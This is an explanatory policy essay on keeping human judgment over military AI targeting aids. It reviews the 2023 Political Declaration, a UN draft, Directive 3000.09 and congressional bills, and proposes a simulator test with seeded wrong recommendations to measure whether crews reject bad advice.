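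More than 50 states have endorsed the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), an American initiative. Under the declaration, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its capabilities and limitations, so that they can judge when to use it and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding and gives no measure of success. Training against automation bias alone could also make algorithm aversion worse.

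A United Nations expert group has been negotiating a text on lethal autonomous weapons, with a mandate to report to a treaty review conference in 2026. Its draft of May 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combining the competing terms "judgement" and "control". The draft concerned weapons that engage targets without human intervention, so it would not cover a pilot who fires because of a false label or an officer who approves a list of targets drawn up by software. Later drafts may differ.

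### Four questions for each rule

The table compares the American texts and the declaration on four points that the experiments and accidents suggest matter most.

| | Must confidence be shown and tested? | Must crews learn when the system fails? | Must they have time to decide? | Must tests prove that they reject bad advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No, only system status | Partly, as "limitations" | Only in part: operators of supervised weapons must be able to stop them before unacceptable damage | No, though interfaces and training must be shown to allow judgment |
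| House draft, Section 1513 | Not specified | Training must match the risk | "Realistic" override, with no minimum time | Not specified |
| Coons-Reed bill | No | Partly, as "limitations" | A means to disengage, with no minimum time | No, though the bill repeats the directive's test of judgment |
| Political Declaration | No | Partly, as "limitations" | No | No, though training should reduce automation bias |

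The gaps are easier to defend in some columns than in others. No single minimum time would suit both a missile attack and a strike planned a week ahead, though a rule could require designers to show that crews have more time than they need to notice, check and act. The experiments on confidence displays also found that a percentage is not always the best way to show doubt. The gap in the last column is harder to defend because that column concerns whether human control works at all. One alert crew pressing the right button once could count as a demonstration that an interface "allows" judgment.

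### A test with seeded errors

A better test would mix wrong recommendations with right ones in realistic missions and count how often crews follow or override each kind. Crews would fly in a simulator with their usual workload, radio traffic and rules of engagement. For example, 10% of the recommendations might be wrong. Some errors should follow patterns crews learned in training, and others should be new to them. A few missions should include a hidden equipment fault, such as a failed friend-or-foe system. Crews should not know how many errors to expect.

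The testers would record:

- the share of wrong recommendations that crews reject, and the share of right ones;
- wrongful shots and missed enemies, counted separately;
- whether each rejection came in time to change the outcome, with a late one counted as an acceptance;
- which evidence the crew looked at before deciding;
- threats that the software missed and the crew also missed.

Other crews should identify the same contacts without the software. If they get 99% right and crews with the software reject only 95% of its errors, the software is causing some mistakes that crews would not have made without it.

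The number of seeded errors the test needs depends on the standard. Suppose crews must reject at least 90% of wrong "hostile" labels, and the testers want no more than a 5% chance of passing a force that only just reaches that rate. The table shows three ways to do this, assuming each trial is independent.

| Wrong labels in the test | Most that crews may accept | Chance of passing if crews really reject 90% | Chance of passing if they really reject 95% |
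|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 5% | 23% |
| 61 | 2 | 5% | 41% |
| 200 | 12 | 3% | 80% |

The smallest test is easy to run but would fail most forces that are comfortably above the standard. A test with 200 errors would be fairer, but even that is too few if each crew meets many of them, because a crew that misses one error is more likely to miss another. The usual correction multiplies the number of errors by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of errors each crew meets and r is the correlation between a crew's results. With ten errors per crew and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so the test needs 380 errors and 38 crews.

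If one recommendation in ten were wrong, those crews would see 3,800 recommendations, or 100 each, which they could complete in five missions of 20. Their responses to the 3,420 correct recommendations would show whether they had passed merely by being suspicious. By the formula given earlier, crews who catch 95% of the errors of an aid that is right 90% of the time improve on its accuracy only if they reject fewer than about 10.5% of its correct recommendations. For decisions to fire, the commander's weighting of wrongful kills and missed enemies should replace this simple count.

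The same recordings could test a confidence display. If 900 labels marked 90% are independent, their measured accuracy will usually fall within two percentage points of the true figure. With 100 labels, the margin is about six points, which is too wide to tell whether labels marked 90% are actually right 95% of the time.

Crews in a simulator expect tricks, so they will probably catch more errors there than in combat. Spreading the seeded errors over months of ordinary training, with a debriefing after each mission, would reduce this problem. The services could not repeat the whole test after every software update, but they could replay recorded contacts through each new version and bring crews back only when the system had started making errors on contacts where crews had learned to trust it.

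### Flexible and firm wording

Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on this technology may be out of date six months after officials write it. Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for updating the directive at the Pentagon, said it was made adaptable for that reason. A fixed rule can also be wrong from the start, since a firing threshold that suits a patrol near an airline route would be far too high for missile defence. Flexible wording can still produce a workable procedure. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revised directive, with its flow chart and new working group, had turned a vague review into one that officials could carry out, without major new limits on weapons.

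Human Rights Watch (2023) called the same directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* argued in October 2026 for robust limits in the defence bill. Flexible wording is weak because almost no result can violate it. If crews accept 60% of false labels in a trial, an official from the department that wants the weapon can still find that the level of human judgment was "appropriate". Even Horowitz, who is not very worried about the revision, thinks Congress could make a difference by writing human decisions about force into law.

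The two sides could agree on testing. A rule could require every service to run the seeded-error test, give crews the results for each condition they can recognise, and report those results to Congress. The pass mark could still vary with the weapon, and an official who set it too low would have to defend a specific number. For a planned strike on a building, a commander might require officers, who would have hours to check each target, to catch 99% of the wrong ones. For a ship's missile defence, the standard might allow many shots at harmless objects but very few missed missiles.
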